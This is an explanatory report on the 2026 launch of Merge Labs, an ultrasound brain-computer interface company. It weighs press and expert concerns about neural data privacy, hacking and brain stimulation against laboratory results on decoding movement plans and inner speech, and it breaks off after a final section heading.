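# Neural privacy and security concerns raised by the launch of Merge Labs

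## What Merge Labs announced and how its interface is meant to work

Merge Labs is an American company working on brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), systems that measure brain activity and turn it into commands or information for a computer. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded it, and OpenAI is an investor. At its launch on 15 January 2026, the company described a plan to link brains and AI without implants in brain tissue, first for patients and eventually for the general public. Although the company has no product, commentators soon asked who would hold the data such a device collects, whether someone could hack it, and whether outsiders could use it to gain access to a user's brain. The answers depend heavily on what the device would measure, where it would sit, and whether it would also stimulate the brain.

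### The launch

Merge Labs started with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, the private investment firm Bain Capital, the video game developer Gabe Newell and others. Butterfly Network (2026), an ultrasound chip maker that has since become the company's supplier, also lists Interface Fund and Fifty Years among the investors. The size of OpenAI's investment is unknown, as The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs* noted at the time.

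Three of the six founders are scientists. Mikhail Shapiro is a professor of chemical and medical engineering at Caltech. Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech, a non-profit that builds ultrasound-based BCIs. The other three are Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, who know each other through Tools for Humanity and its World project, a global system for verifying identity. Blania runs World and Altman has been its main backer, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, which includes an interview with all the founders except Altman.

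OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) lists Altman as a founder "in a personal capacity", which presumably means he is not acting for OpenAI there. The separation looks weak, since OpenAI, which he runs, is both an investor and a research partner. OpenAI promised to work with Merge Labs on "scientific foundation models" (large general-purpose models that researchers can adapt to many problems) and other tools to speed up the research. It also expects future interfaces to use AI that can "interpret intent, adapt to individuals" and cope with weak, noisy signals. An AI system has to learn from a person's brain data to adapt to them. OpenAI did not say which of the two companies would store that data or train models on it.

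Altman had already said at a press dinner in August 2025 that he would like to "think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", R&D World reported. He added, "Maybe I want read-only." The founders' plans allow for both a read-only interface, which only measures the brain, and a read-write interface, which also stimulates it.

### From brain signal to computer command

Every BCI needs a sensor that picks up some physical trace of brain activity. A decoder, now usually a machine-learning model, uses that trace to estimate what the person sees, intends, says inwardly or feels. The computer then acts on the estimate, for example by moving a cursor or displaying a word. The user sees the result and adjusts, creating a feedback loop.

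Casey Harrell, who has the degenerative nerve disease ALS and cannot reliably move his mouth or hands, uses such a system almost every day. When he tries to speak, the signals never reach his muscles, but the attempt still produces distinctive activity in his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. Four arrays of tiny electrodes record this activity there, and software translates it into words in real time. Harrell wrote his part of *Living life through a brain-computer interface* this way.

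Harrell has to make an effort to use a BCI, but not all BCIs require one. *Consent in flux*, an article on informed consent among BCI users, distinguishes three types. Active BCIs require a mental task, such as imagining a movement. Reactive BCIs rely on the user's attention to an outside stimulus. Passive BCIs measure ongoing brain activity without any voluntary act. Passive BCIs bear most directly on privacy because they collect data whether or not the user means to send any.

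The choice of sensor sets the limits on everything that follows. Implanted electrodes sit right beside neurons and can catch them firing, millisecond by millisecond. They reach only a few millimetres into the brain, though, and detect only the cells near them, and scarring can blunt their signal over time. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that even a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. (Aleph is a start-up with an ultrasound device of its own to promote, but the general point is not in dispute.)

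Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is also fast, needs no surgery and covers the whole head. But its recordings are blurred because electric fields spread out between the neurons and the scalp, and adding more sensors does not undo the spreading.

Ultrasound can image centimetres deep into the brain. Norman told Core Memory that it can take in "huge swaths, if not the entire brain" while resolving detail down to a tenth of a millimetre. Coverage so far is smaller. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), a survey of brain-recording methods, says that the best probes can reportedly image over 30% of the human brain by volume. That is still far more than any electrode array can cover, but ultrasound is slower because of what it detects.

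### The planned design

Functional ultrasound imaging is the method that exists today. An array of transducers sends pulses of sound into the tissue and records the echoes, some of which come from moving blood cells. When neurons in a region become more active, more blood flows there, and a series of images shows where the flow has risen. The scanner therefore measures blood flow, and researchers infer neural activity from it.

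Neurons fire within milliseconds, whereas the blood response takes seconds to build up. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a review of brain signals and the models that decode them, notes that a faster scanner does not remove this delay and only takes more pictures of the same slow change. Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, which summarises a news story in *Nature*, states that the delay makes it impossible to read a person's intentions in real time. This seems too strong, because Caltech's *Ultrasound enables less invasive brain–machine interfaces* describes a system from the laboratories of Shapiro and his colleague Richard Andersen that decoded planned movements from ultrasound images with very little delay. But such experiments used monkeys, and predicting a planned movement is much easier than keeping up with speech.

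Merge Labs hopes to avoid relying on signals from the blood, or at least to supplement them with something better. The founders told Core Memory that their first line of research combines ultrasound with molecular reporters, which are proteins placed in cells to make the cells' activity easier to detect. Biologists have long used a similar method with light, giving an animal's neurons a fluorescent protein and watching the cells under a microscope. Sound travels much farther through brain tissue than light does, and Shapiro describes his laboratory's work as developing "the ultrasound analog" of those methods.

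The most obvious candidates are gas vesicles, air-filled protein structures a few hundred nanometres long or less, which scatter ultrasound strongly. If a vesicle's echo changed whenever its host neuron became active, a scanner could track the neuron directly instead of the blood vessel that feeds it, improving both speed and detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* treats gas vesicles as a key step towards direct ultrasonic measurement, and suggests that ultrasound methods together might one day record whole brains in single-cell detail in animals as large as mice. For larger brains, it suggests only that coverage could be broader than other methods now give, and it expects substantial engineering problems in both cases. The founders did not tell Core Memory which protein they intend to use.

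An AI model decodes the stream of echoes from a large part of the brain, but only after it has learned which patterns go with which intentions in that particular person. OpenAI's interest in "limited and noisy signals" concerns this stage.

Ultrasound can alter brain activity as well as read it. In focused ultrasound stimulation, several beams meet at one spot in the brain, where changes in pressure alter how often neurons fire. Shapiro told Core Memory that ultrasound could "potentially" modulate brain activity and that other researchers are working on it, but he did not promise the feature. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of *Nature*, the company has also hinted at adding sonogenetics, the genetic alteration of cells so that they respond to ultrasound. The Salk Institute credits the term to its researcher Chalasani, whose group reported in 2015 that a roundworm protein makes cells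 sensitive to ultrasound. When the group put the protein into worm neurons that normally lack it, a burst of ultrasound activated them. Neurotech Reports' *Sonogenetics Offers Promise to Startup Neurotech Firms* lists some of the difficulties: the protein can end up in the wrong cells, and its reaction speed limits how precisely anyone can time the control of a neuron.

### Is it "without surgery"?

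The Merge Labs launch announcement, as reported by Chowdhry (2026) in *Merge Labs*, describes BCIs that are "much less invasive" and that avoid implants into brain tissue. A device inside the skull could still fit that description. Some coverage has gone further than the company. Before the launch, R&D World suggested that the company might build its interface on sensing "rather than surgery", and several later reports called the technology non-invasive.

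Core Memory's reporter wrote that an early device might rest on the dura, the protective membrane around the brain, and that an external device might follow "one day". He was not quoting the founders, but Il Sole 24 Ore likewise places the sensors just below the skull, which would require a surgeon to open the bone. The founders' earlier work also aimed at an implant. When Butterfly Network announced a partnership with Forest Neurotech in October 2023, it described the goal as "the first implanted, whole-brain neural interface".

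The skull is an obstacle because it absorbs and distorts sound. A beam that stimulates neurons has to cross the bone once, while an imaging pulse has to cross it, scatter off something tiny and then cross it again. This helps explain a difference between stimulating the brain and reading it. *Ultrasound Brain–Computer Interfaces for Transcranial Closed-Loop Neuromodulation* (Yin and Tu, 2026) reports that ultrasound can already stimulate the human brain from outside the head, but researchers who have used it to read human brain activity during a task have relied on surgery to let the sound in. For a read-write device, writing is therefore currently easier than reading to do without surgery.

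Efforts to read the brain through the intact skull made some progress in 2026. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* cites an experiment by Vienneau and colleagues, who measured how blood vessels in the brain reacted when 13 people held their breath. Holding one's breath changes blood flow across much of the brain, so this signal is far cruder than the one that accompanies an intended word. In June, Aleph published a three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, taken through the skull with the help of microbubbles, tiny gas bubbles that strengthen the echo. The image shows anatomy, and Aleph did not decode anything from it. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that another start-up, Bridge Neurotech, had raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound and no surgery, using Butterfly's chips.

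Another difficulty is that human neurons do not make molecular reporters on their own. The founders would not tell Core Memory how they plan to get these proteins into the brain. Core Memory's journalist presumed that it would take gene therapy, which carries new genetic instructions into cells. The journalist added that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

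A headset that tracked only blood flow might eventually need neither surgery nor gene therapy, but it would be slow. The faster, more detailed version that would justify the company's talk of high bandwidth probably requires a genetic change to the user's neurons. Reversing a gene therapy is much harder than taking off a headset, and "non-invasive" may not be the right word for a product that depends on gene therapy.

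### Timescale and the promise on privacy

Merge Labs plans to start with people who have an injury or disease and later make products that extend the abilities of healthy people. Norman told Core Memory that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum", and that the technologies that restore lost functions will eventually create new ones. On this view, the company's work for patients is also groundwork for a consumer device, and its early choices about data could easily carry over to that device.

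Merge Labs says in its launch announcement that developing the interface calls for thinking "in decades rather than years", although it will try to shorten the wait. Blania conceded to Core Memory that "there's still a lot of scientific risk".

The announcement's only privacy commitment is that Merge Labs must be proactive in making the technology "safe, privacy preserving, accessible, and beneficial to users and society". Chowdhry observed that the company gave no details of governance structures or technical safeguards. The phrase does not specify whether raw brain signals would stay on the device, how long the company would keep them, whether OpenAI could train models on them, or what would happen to them if someone bought the company. It is reasonable for a research laboratory not to have settled all of these questions at this stage, but without answers the promise is a statement of intent,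 and nobody can yet check whether the company has kept it.

Later statements have added little beyond technical and commercial detail. On 1 September 2026, Merge Labs and Butterfly announced a multi-year licence that lets Merge use Butterfly's ultrasound chips to develop its own systems. Merge will pay upfront and milestone fees and has committed to buying hardware. Butterfly expects royalties on future commercial sales, so both companies are at least planning for a product. Aflalo said the aim was to take "the fastest and safest path" to the best technology. The press release gives no date for a product or a human trial, and it does not mention privacy. Merge Labs' undated hiring page does not mention privacy either, and repeats the goal of connecting with neurons through "molecules instead of electrodes". As of early December 2026, Merge Labs' only public commitment on handling neural data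 appears to be the words "privacy preserving".

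## What press coverage and commentators warned about

Criticism of Merge Labs began five months before the launch, when reports emerged that Altman was helping to set up a BCI company with a valuation of about $850 million. Commentators knew little about the technology then, so they wrote mainly about Altman, his competitors and the regulators. Later criticism focused on brain data. Articles about the company rarely mentioned hacking, although ethicists and security researchers were warning that BCIs in general could be hacked.

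### Warnings before the launch

The novelist Ewan Morrison, writing in UnHerd (2025) on 15 August, feared that OpenAI's arrival would push BCI companies to cut corners, killing thousands of animals in rushed experiments and putting patients at risk. All his evidence was about Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company. He cited the deaths of 1,500 animals in its laboratories and the malfunction of its first human implant, in which 85% of the electrode threads pulled out of the patient's brain. He quoted one expert, Marcello Ienca, a professor of AI and neuroscience ethics at the Technical University of Munich, who said that Neuralink "seems to sidestep established protocols".

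The parallel is loose because Merge Labs does not plan to put electrodes into brain tissue, so it cannot repeat that particular failure. But a gene therapy for the brain would still need animal tests and human trials, which a company in a hurry could also rush. Morrison did not mention data or hacking.

On 20 August, Nita Farahany, a Duke University law professor who writes about neurotechnology and freedom of thought, published *The Tech Titans Are Coming for Your Brain* (Farahany, 2025). She was more concerned with whether anyone in Washington would stop Altman than with what he might do. She listed the money that four BCI companies had recently raised, from $87 million for Paradromics to $650 million for Neuralink, and described the field as a race for market dominance. She pointed to America's AI Action Plan, a July 2025 White House policy directing agencies to remove regulations that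 "unduly burden AI innovation". She said this extended to investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency. She expected competition with China to weaken oversight further.

Farahany's argument rests on a published policy, not on how well the technology works. It is still a forecast, since the policy does not show that the commission would ignore a company that misused brain data. She also described the likely product more accurately than many later writers. Citing earlier reports, she wrote of an implanted ultrasound device that works with genetically modified brain cells, rather than a headset.

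Open MIC's *Are We Ready for “the Merge?”*, published on 2 October 2025, was the earliest of these pieces to connect Merge Labs with misuse of brain data. Open MIC is a non-profit that analyses technology companies for investors, so it treated privacy partly as a legal risk to the companies. It noted that several countries had suspended Tools for Humanity's eye-scanning project over data protection. It also said that "experts" wanted stronger laws, but did not name any.

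### The launch

Neither of the two fullest first-hand accounts of the launch, OpenAI's announcement and a long article in Core Memory, discussed privacy or hacking. The Core Memory article was not simply promotional, since it did cover the scientific risks. On data, readers had only the brief promise that Chowdhry quoted on the same day.

Other reporters focused on Altman. Waite wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's plan to put AI inside our minds* (Dazed, 16 January 2026) that Altman had already come for people's eyeballs and now wanted their brains. Waite also pointed out that Altman was on both sides of OpenAI's investment. Hypebeast reported in *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet* that the deal had revived debate about Altman's overlapping roles. Neither article cited an expert on neurotechnology.

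Merge Labs' conflict of interest could lead to a privacy breach. If OpenAI wanted brain recordings to train its models, Merge Labs would be expected to refuse, but one of its founders runs OpenAI. That overlap removes some of the resistance that would normally exist between two companies with different owners. Nobody has reported such a request, and neither Waite nor Hypebeast raised this scenario.

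In the same week, the engineer Mischa Dohler wrote on his website, in *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs*, that the promise to avoid implants "shifts the debate toward privacy, consent, and equitable access". This seems right, because brain surgery limits the number of users and puts each of them under a doctor's care, while a device that anyone could buy would do neither.

### Company ownership and use of brain data

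*Tech oligarchs on the brain*, a January 2026 editorial in the Journal of the Norwegian Medical Association, argued that the owners of social media platforms had turned data about people's lives into profit and political influence, and that society must not let them own data taken directly from the brain as well. It cited experiments in which researchers had reconstructed words from neural data and mental images from EEG, and brain-imaging studies that might be able to detect sexual orientation and political ideology. It also cited a 2024 survey in which 29 of 30 neurotechnology companies stated no limits on the neural data they could collect.

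This is much better support than most of the press coverage offered, but very little of it concerns Merge Labs. The author lists the company with Neuralink and Synchron, which makes an implant that sits in a blood vessel, and describes all three as specialists in neuroimplants. None of the experiments used the molecular reporters that Merge Labs hopes to develop. The case against the company therefore rests on the comparison with social media. That comparison is too mild in one respect, because people choose what to post but could not choose what a passive BCI records. But social media companies had billions of users and a working advertising business when they engaged in the practices criticized in the editorial, while Merge Labs has no users.

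An opinion article devoted to Merge Labs, published in the Texas Orator on 15 April 2026, asked whether users would own the data their brains generate, whether a company could store, analyse and sell it, and whether a government could demand access in the name of safety or productivity. Most other critics worried only about companies, not governments. The questions are good ones, but the article cited no experts or studies. It also presented a gene therapy combined with a wearable ultrasound device as the settled design, one that "will create a device capable of reading thoughts", although Merge Labs has not settled on that design.

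Other writers made more cautious claims. Kurt Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, mentioned Merge Labs in an early 2026 article about Gestala, a Chinese company that plans to treat chronic pain with focused ultrasound. He called brain data "deeply personal" and said it would need clear rules, but added that readers were not about to buy a brain helmet at an electronics store.

Specialists who discussed brain data in general were more specific about what it might reveal. Ienca told Scientific American, in *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, that EEG can detect small voltage changes within hundreds of milliseconds of a person perceiving something. Those changes could show how the person's attention and decision-making relate to that thing. For example, a company with such data might learn that an advertisement had caught someone's attention without knowing anything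 about their inner monologue. Ethicists also told the magazine that a big technology company could suddenly bring EEG headsets into widespread use. The magazine's example was Apple, which patented a design for earphones with EEG sensors in 2023, but a company with OpenAI's backing also fits the description.

By the spring, Carme Artigas, co-chair of the UN's advisory body on AI, had told a conference in Spain that the sale of neural data was one of two major AI risks, according to OECD's *UN AI Advisor Warns of Risks* (2026). The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, listed her warning in its public record of AI incidents and hazards as a plausible future harm because she had not reported an actual one.

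### Neural hacking

Neural hacking means unauthorised access to a BCI or its data, or interference with its signals, software or stimulation. It is a separate concern from how a company uses neural data, because a company could follow its privacy policy and still have its users' recordings stolen.

Among the articles about Merge Labs, only Open MIC clearly raised the possibility of hacking. It briefly named "unauthorized access to or misuse of sensitive neural data" as a chief concern but described no attack. It also said that if a BCI carries out an action, it may be hard to decide how far the user is liable. A hacked device would make that even harder. Open MIC suggested that some companies might avoid part of the problem by measuring something other than the brain. Its example was AlterEgo, a start-up whose wearable detects faint nerve and muscle signals in the face and throat when a person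 silently forms words. AlterEgo promotes this as a privacy safeguard because the device does not try to decode thought directly.

Farahany gave a more useful account of hacking in an interview with The Record, a cybersecurity news site, by distinguishing between accessing someone's thoughts and changing them. An intruder could access thoughts through a read-only interface, but changing them by acting directly on the brain requires a device that can stimulate it. Other writers have blurred this difference. A general article on brain wearables in Scientific American warned that hackers might intercept PINs as people think of them, manipulate emotions or even trigger physical pain, and suggested that such a world "may soon arrive". But a hacker could not use an EEG headset that only records to cause pain.

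Warnings from security specialists vary in weight. In May 2026 Kaspersky, a security firm that sells protection against hackers, listed threats to BCIs among four emerging risks, but the OECD's *Kaspersky Warns of Emerging Cognitive AI Risks to Privacy and Autonomy* (2026) noted that no specific incidents had occurred. Madhavapeddy (2026) wrote in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* that BCI software has "an enormous and unguarded attack surface", meaning that intruders have many possible ways in. His warning deserves more attention because he is a computer scientist who has looked for such flaws himself. However, he was writing about BCIs in general, and nobody can yet test the software of a Merge Labs product.

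### Remote access to the brain

The most dramatic claims were about the possibility of brain stimulation. Critics generally imagined that the device's maker, a government or a hacker might influence the brain of someone already using the device through it. The articles about Merge Labs do not suggest that anyone could aim ultrasound at a stranger across the street.

*Tech oligarchs on the brain* argues that once a device can record neural data, "it may also be possible to transmit information back", and notes that several companies openly want two-way communication between the brain and AI. The editorial also cites a 2023 warning from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, that neurotechnology could allow direct access to the brain and manipulation of its structures. The Texas Orator article goes much further, imagining people uploading boxing skills or Shakespeare and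 sending thoughts to one another, because an interface that reads a thought "can also transmit it".

This does not follow, because recording a pattern of activity and recreating it are separate technical problems, and many existing BCIs only record. In *My First Real AI Nervous Moment*, the investor and podcaster James Altucher made a similar leap, writing as if Merge Labs already modified neurons so that a device outside the skull could read and stimulate them. He also implied that OpenAI had invested $250 million in the company, but that was roughly the total from all its investors.

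Neural engineer T.K. Kozai responded to such fears in *Aren't you worried about mind control?* (Kozai, 2026). He compared the brain to an office building in which one office sends another a request and gets a meaningful reply. Stimulation, he wrote, is more like putting a charge on the wires in the walls, so every office receives a garbled message and no one knows who sent it or why. When researchers stimulate the hand area of the brain through electrodes, people report buzzing or tapping rather than natural touch. When they stimulate the visual area, people see spots that do not form a picture.

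Kozai's examples make uploading Shakespeare seem very remote, but an unwanted garbled signal could still distress or harm someone. His evidence comes from electrodes, and ultrasound affects neurons differently. Still, he gives a better idea of what stimulation feels like than any of the writers who predicted thought control.

An AI system that could detect a user's reactions as they happened might also persuade them more effectively through an ordinary screen, without any brain stimulation. Waite quoted the 2017 essay "The Merge", in which Altman wrote that phones already "control us" and that search engines "decide what we think". Altman regarded this as an early stage of the union of humans and machines, and thought it "probably cannot be stopped".

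### Calls for oversight

The critics agreed that brain data needs rules, but few said who should write them or what they should contain. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* called urgently for national and international regulation, especially of who owns data taken from the brain. It clearly opposed ownership by the companies but did not say who should own the data instead. Giving ownership to users might achieve little by itself, since they could sign it away by accepting the long terms required to make a headset work.

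The Texas Orator article said democracies must set clear boundaries around neural data. It proposed public oversight, independent auditing and strong protection for whistleblowers, and said only that these "could potentially" keep the technology from exploiting people. Audits and whistleblowers suit this problem well because outsiders cannot see what a company does with recordings on its own servers. The article did not say which agency would be in charge, what the auditors would inspect, or what would happen to a company that failed an audit.

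Open MIC asked for explicit consent to the collection, storage and use of neural data, and reported calls to revise existing privacy laws to cover it. Knutsson wanted regulators, hospitals and companies to decide how such data is stored, shared and protected. Farahany's warning applies to all these proposals, since a rule does little if the agency responsible has instructions not to burden the industry. In Europe, official advisers have at least taken up the subject. *Governing neuro-AI*, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's advice to the European Commission, came out in September 2026.

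None of Merge Labs' critics seriously considered whether it is too early to regulate the company. In the White House plan that Farahany criticised, the objection to regulation is its cost, not its timing. There is still a reasonable case for waiting. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the technology would take decades to develop. Lawmakers who wrote detailed rules now would have to guess whether it will sit inside the skull, whether it will need gene therapy and whether it will stimulate the brain.

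The Texas Orator argued that failing to prepare "guarantees vulnerability", which is too strong, because countries could still pass laws once a working device was in sight. A better reason to prepare now is that the questions about data do not depend on the device's design. Companies already sell headsets that record brain activity, and a rule about who may keep or sell those recordings could apply to them today and to Merge Labs later. Rules on brain stimulation could more easily wait until Merge Labs has shown what its device would do.

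## What laboratory studies show about reading thoughts from brain activity

Many warnings about Merge Labs assume that its device would read thoughts. Because the device does not exist, the best guide to what an early version could reveal is the experiments of two founders, Shapiro and Norman, who spent years decoding brain activity with ultrasound before they started the company. Other teams have decoded more using electrodes inside the brain, and their results suggest what might become possible if molecular reporters ever give ultrasound a comparable signal.

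A decoder's accuracy means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy of random guessing. An accuracy of 60% is poor with two equally likely options, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, but impressive with fifty, where guessing would be right 2% of the time.

### Movement plans in monkeys

In *Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (2023), Griggs, Norman and colleagues removed a piece of skull about 24 mm square from each of two rhesus macaques. They placed an ultrasound probe just above the dura, over the posterior parietal cortex, a region that helps to plan movements. Each monkey stared at the centre of a screen while a target appeared to the left or right. It had to remember the position, wait, and then look there. Meanwhile, the scanner produced two images a second.

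After 100 successful trials had provided labelled examples, the monkey kept its eyes on the centre while the decoder estimated where it planned to look from the last three images of the waiting period. With two targets (chance 50%), the decoder was right about 75% of the time for one monkey and 62% for the other. When it started with data from an earlier day, it learned faster and averaged 80% and 67%. With eight targets (chance 12.5%), it reached 45% in one session with the first monkey, and most of its errors were next to the correct target. For the second monkey, its estimates were off by about 71° on average, compared with 90° for random guesses.

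Griggs and colleagues describe this performance as comparable to that of EEG, which records from the scalp, although their ultrasound method required a hole in the skull. They had good reasons to expect improvement, because their probe imaged only one flat slice of brain, most of that slice contributed nothing to the decoding, and their decoder was simple.

The decoder's durability may be the more important result for privacy. The 45% session began with data 42 days old. Electrodes tend to lose track of individual neurons between days, so researchers usually retrain their decoders for each session. Ultrasound images show blood vessels, which researchers can use as landmarks to align old recordings with new ones. Patients would benefit from skipping the retraining, but their recordings could also stay useful for months to whoever held them.

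### Human recordings through a window in the skull

The first person to have functional ultrasound imaging while awake and outside an operating room was a man who needed a skull implant after a traumatic brain injury. Rabut, Norman and colleagues designed a plastic implant for him that lets ultrasound through, as described in *Functional ultrasound imaging of human brain activity* (2024). It was 4 mm thick, with a 2 mm window over the parietal and motor areas, according to Caltech's *Window into the brain*. He played a connect-the-dots video game and strummed a guitar while a probe on his scalp recorded changes in blood volume in his brain. A decoder could detect from these recordings whether he was playing the game.

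Charles Liu, the neurosurgeon on the team, told Caltech that the data "indicated intentions", such as moving the joystick. But the man was moving the joystick at the time, so the experiment could not separate his intention from the action.

*Functional ultrasound imaging through a human cranial window for mesoscopic mapping* (Lin, Callier and colleagues, 2026) describes harder tasks that the same man performed two years later. When he moved his wrist, a finger, his lips or his tongue, the decoder identified the body part with 95% accuracy, against a chance level of 25%. When he moved one of the five fingers on one hand, it identified the correct finger 78% of the time, against 20% by chance, and most errors were between neighbouring fingers. Shapiro co-authored the paper.

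These are the strongest human results with functional ultrasound so far, but the accuracies come from a single participant's best sessions, and the team decoded the recordings afterwards rather than live. The man had to repeat each movement for 16 to 25 seconds to produce a strong enough signal. When Lin and colleagues tried the decoder on recordings from other days without retraining it, accuracy fell to about 70% for body parts and 40–45% for fingers. He also made the movements rather than imagining them, so a camera pointed at his hand would have identified them more accurately.

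Ultrasound can record brain activity while a person moves, which matters for a consumer product. *Mobile human brain imaging using functional ultrasound* (Soloukey, Verhoef and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch study of two men with ordinary plastic skull implants. In one man, the researchers found the brain area for lip movement and touch in the same place over more than 20 months. They also recorded from him as he walked, pushing the cart of equipment. They mapped where activity occurred but did not try to decode his thoughts.

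### Why blood flow lags, and what molecular reporters would have to change

*Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch* (Mineault, 2026) explains that when neurons fire, they use energy, nearby vessels widen, and extra blood arrives after a delay. A functional ultrasound scanner takes more than a thousand images a second and measures how much each point flickers as red blood cells move through it. The signal can change by as much as 20%, compared with a few per cent in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the same blood response using a large magnet.

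Estimates of the delay differ. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) gives one to two seconds. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, a clear signal appeared about 3.2 seconds after the instruction to move and peaked between six and nine seconds. The 3.2 seconds include the man's reaction time and the time the signal took to grow large enough to stand out after passing through the plastic.

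The monkey decoder worked despite the delay because the animal held one plan in mind while it waited. Speech is much harder to decode this way. People with implanted electrodes have communicated at 62 words a minute, or about one a second. At that pace, the speaker would be six to nine words further on by the time the blood response to one word peaked, and the responses to all those words would overlap. Faster scanning may help a little, although it doesn't remove the delay in the blood response. Griggs and colleagues cite work that tracked blood changes spreading through the brain in steps of about ten milliseconds.

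Slow signals can still be revealing. Researchers using fMRI have reconstructed pictures that people were looking at, including one of a double-decker bus, and Aleph presents those results as the inspiration for its own device. fMRI has obvious drawbacks as a consumer product, but the results show that changes in the brain's blood supply carry information about what a person is seeing. A headset that measured these changes could be too slow for typing and still reveal something about what its user had been looking at, if it could match the detail of an MRI scanner.

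A molecular reporter would avoid the delay only if its echo changed quickly when its neuron fired and changed back before the next burst. Enough neurons would also have to carry the reporter, and the echo would have to stand out from the surrounding tissue and blood. Norman told Core Memory that the company wants reporters that ultrasound can detect "with much higher fidelity than ultrasound by itself". None of the human experiments used such a reporter. If reporters do work, they will also remove one of the main limits on what the device could reveal, so the company's privacy promise would matter more.

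### Imaging through the intact skull

Few healthy people would have part of their skull surgically replaced to use a chatbot, so a mass-market product would probably have to work through bone. Several teams made progress towards this in 2026.

Aleph's June image, the most striking result and the easiest to misread, shows blood vessels, not brain activity. Its fine detail depends on tracking the microbubbles, which the team infused for four minutes. Red blood cells scatter sound far less than the bubbles do, and Aleph acknowledges that its sharpening method works only with bubbles. The company still aims to image without them.

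In *Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull*, Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues (2026) detected the widespread change caused by breath-holding without using bubbles. An earlier account of the work, *Reliable transcranial functional ultrasound in an adult cohort* (2025), reports an average correlation of 0.53 between the signal and the expected pattern, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is a respectable result for a first attempt, but detecting a widespread change does not show that the method can pick out a small active region.

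A related technique, photoacoustic imaging, has now mapped brain activity through intact adult skulls. A laser pulse makes the blood give off ultrasound, so the sound has to cross the skull only once. In *Photoacoustic imaging of human brain function through intact adult skulls*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested it on four healthy adults who tapped their fingers or puckered their lips. The active spots appeared in the expected places and roughly matched those from a powerful MRI scanner. The imaging required 3,072 detectors around the head and a 3D-printed helmet for each person, partly because the skull weakened the signal about a hundredfold. Each map used data from a session of seven and a half minutes, and the team did not try to identify single movements. Luo and colleagues write that this kind of mapping "remains challenging" with ordinary ultrasound.

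Better software may correct some of the distortion that the skull causes in ultrasound images. In *Automatic Aberration Correction for Transcranial Functional and Super-Resolution Ultrasound Imaging* (2026), researchers brushed the whiskers of three mice and imaged their brains through the skull. A response deep in the brain became visible only after the software corrected the distortion. But mouse skulls are very thin, so the result is weak evidence about people.

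The next evidence may come from Bridge Neurotech's first human study. Constantin reported in October that the company was enrolling healthy adults and people with plastic skull implants. Comparing the two groups should make it easier to see how much information is lost through bone.

### Inner speech and an imagined password

Electrodes in the brain have come much closer to what most people mean by reading thoughts. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied inner speech in four people with ALS or a stroke who had electrode arrays in their motor cortex. Inner speech is the silent voice that many people notice when they read or rehearse a phone number.

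The team first tested the decoder on seven short words, so random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. The decoder identified 73% of the words one participant imagined and 98% of the words she tried to say. It also identified 92% of the words another participant only listened to. So an implant meant to pick up what someone is trying to say can also pick up what they hear.

Whole sentences were harder to decode. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14% to 33% of the words wrong, depending on the participant. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, which the team tried with two people, the error rate ranged from 26% to 54%. The participants were cooperating fully and had supplied up to an hour of imagined sentences as training data, on top of earlier recordings of attempted speech.

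Rafael Yuste, a Columbia University neuroscientist who campaigns for laws on brain data, described the results more favorably. In *Breakthroughs in Decoding Speech Have Medical Potential but Raise Privacy Concerns*, Yuste (2025) wrote that the researchers could detect 125,000 imagined words "with 74% precision". The 74% figure was the best result, and 125,000 was the number of words the decoder could choose from, not the number participants imagined. He also warned that EEG caps might do the same outside the clinic, citing studies that had decoded language with such caps. However, a result from electrodes beside the neurons is weak evidence about a sensor on the scalp.

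Aleph's ultrasound work could cause a similar confusion. *Silent speech with ultrasound* (Casecnikovs, Abdullin and colleagues, 2026) reports an error rate of 15.6% on unrestricted silent speech, lower than the brain implants' rate with the large vocabulary. But the probe sat under the chin and imaged the tongue. Users have to mouth the words, so they can keep a thought private by keeping their tongue still.

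The most important tests for privacy were those in which Kunz and colleagues did not ask for inner speech. One participant memorised a sequence of three arrows, and a decoder could tell sequences apart better than chance, apparently because she was silently repeating the directions. The effect vanished when she remembered a drawing of lines instead. Two others counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as they counted, but by only 0.48 and 0.33 per word, compared with one per word in a perfect transcript. The team also asked people to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words then than when they tried to clear their minds, but most of the output was "gibberish", and the researchers did not publish it because they could not tell whether it matched anyone's thoughts.

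The researchers then tested two protections. In the first, they trained the decoder to respond only to attempted speech, which differs measurably from inner speech. In the second, the system ignored inner speech until the user silently said a chosen keyword, which served as a password. Both worked with high accuracy.

These are good protections against a device accidentally revealing a private remark. They do less against a company or anyone else who has the raw recordings, because the password locks the decoder while the electrodes keep recording. Kunz and colleagues also found that a decoder trained only on attempted speech worked on inner speech at better than chance. Anyone with the recordings could therefore use another decoder without a lock. An effective password would have to control what the device stores as well as what it displays.

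### Intentions before awareness

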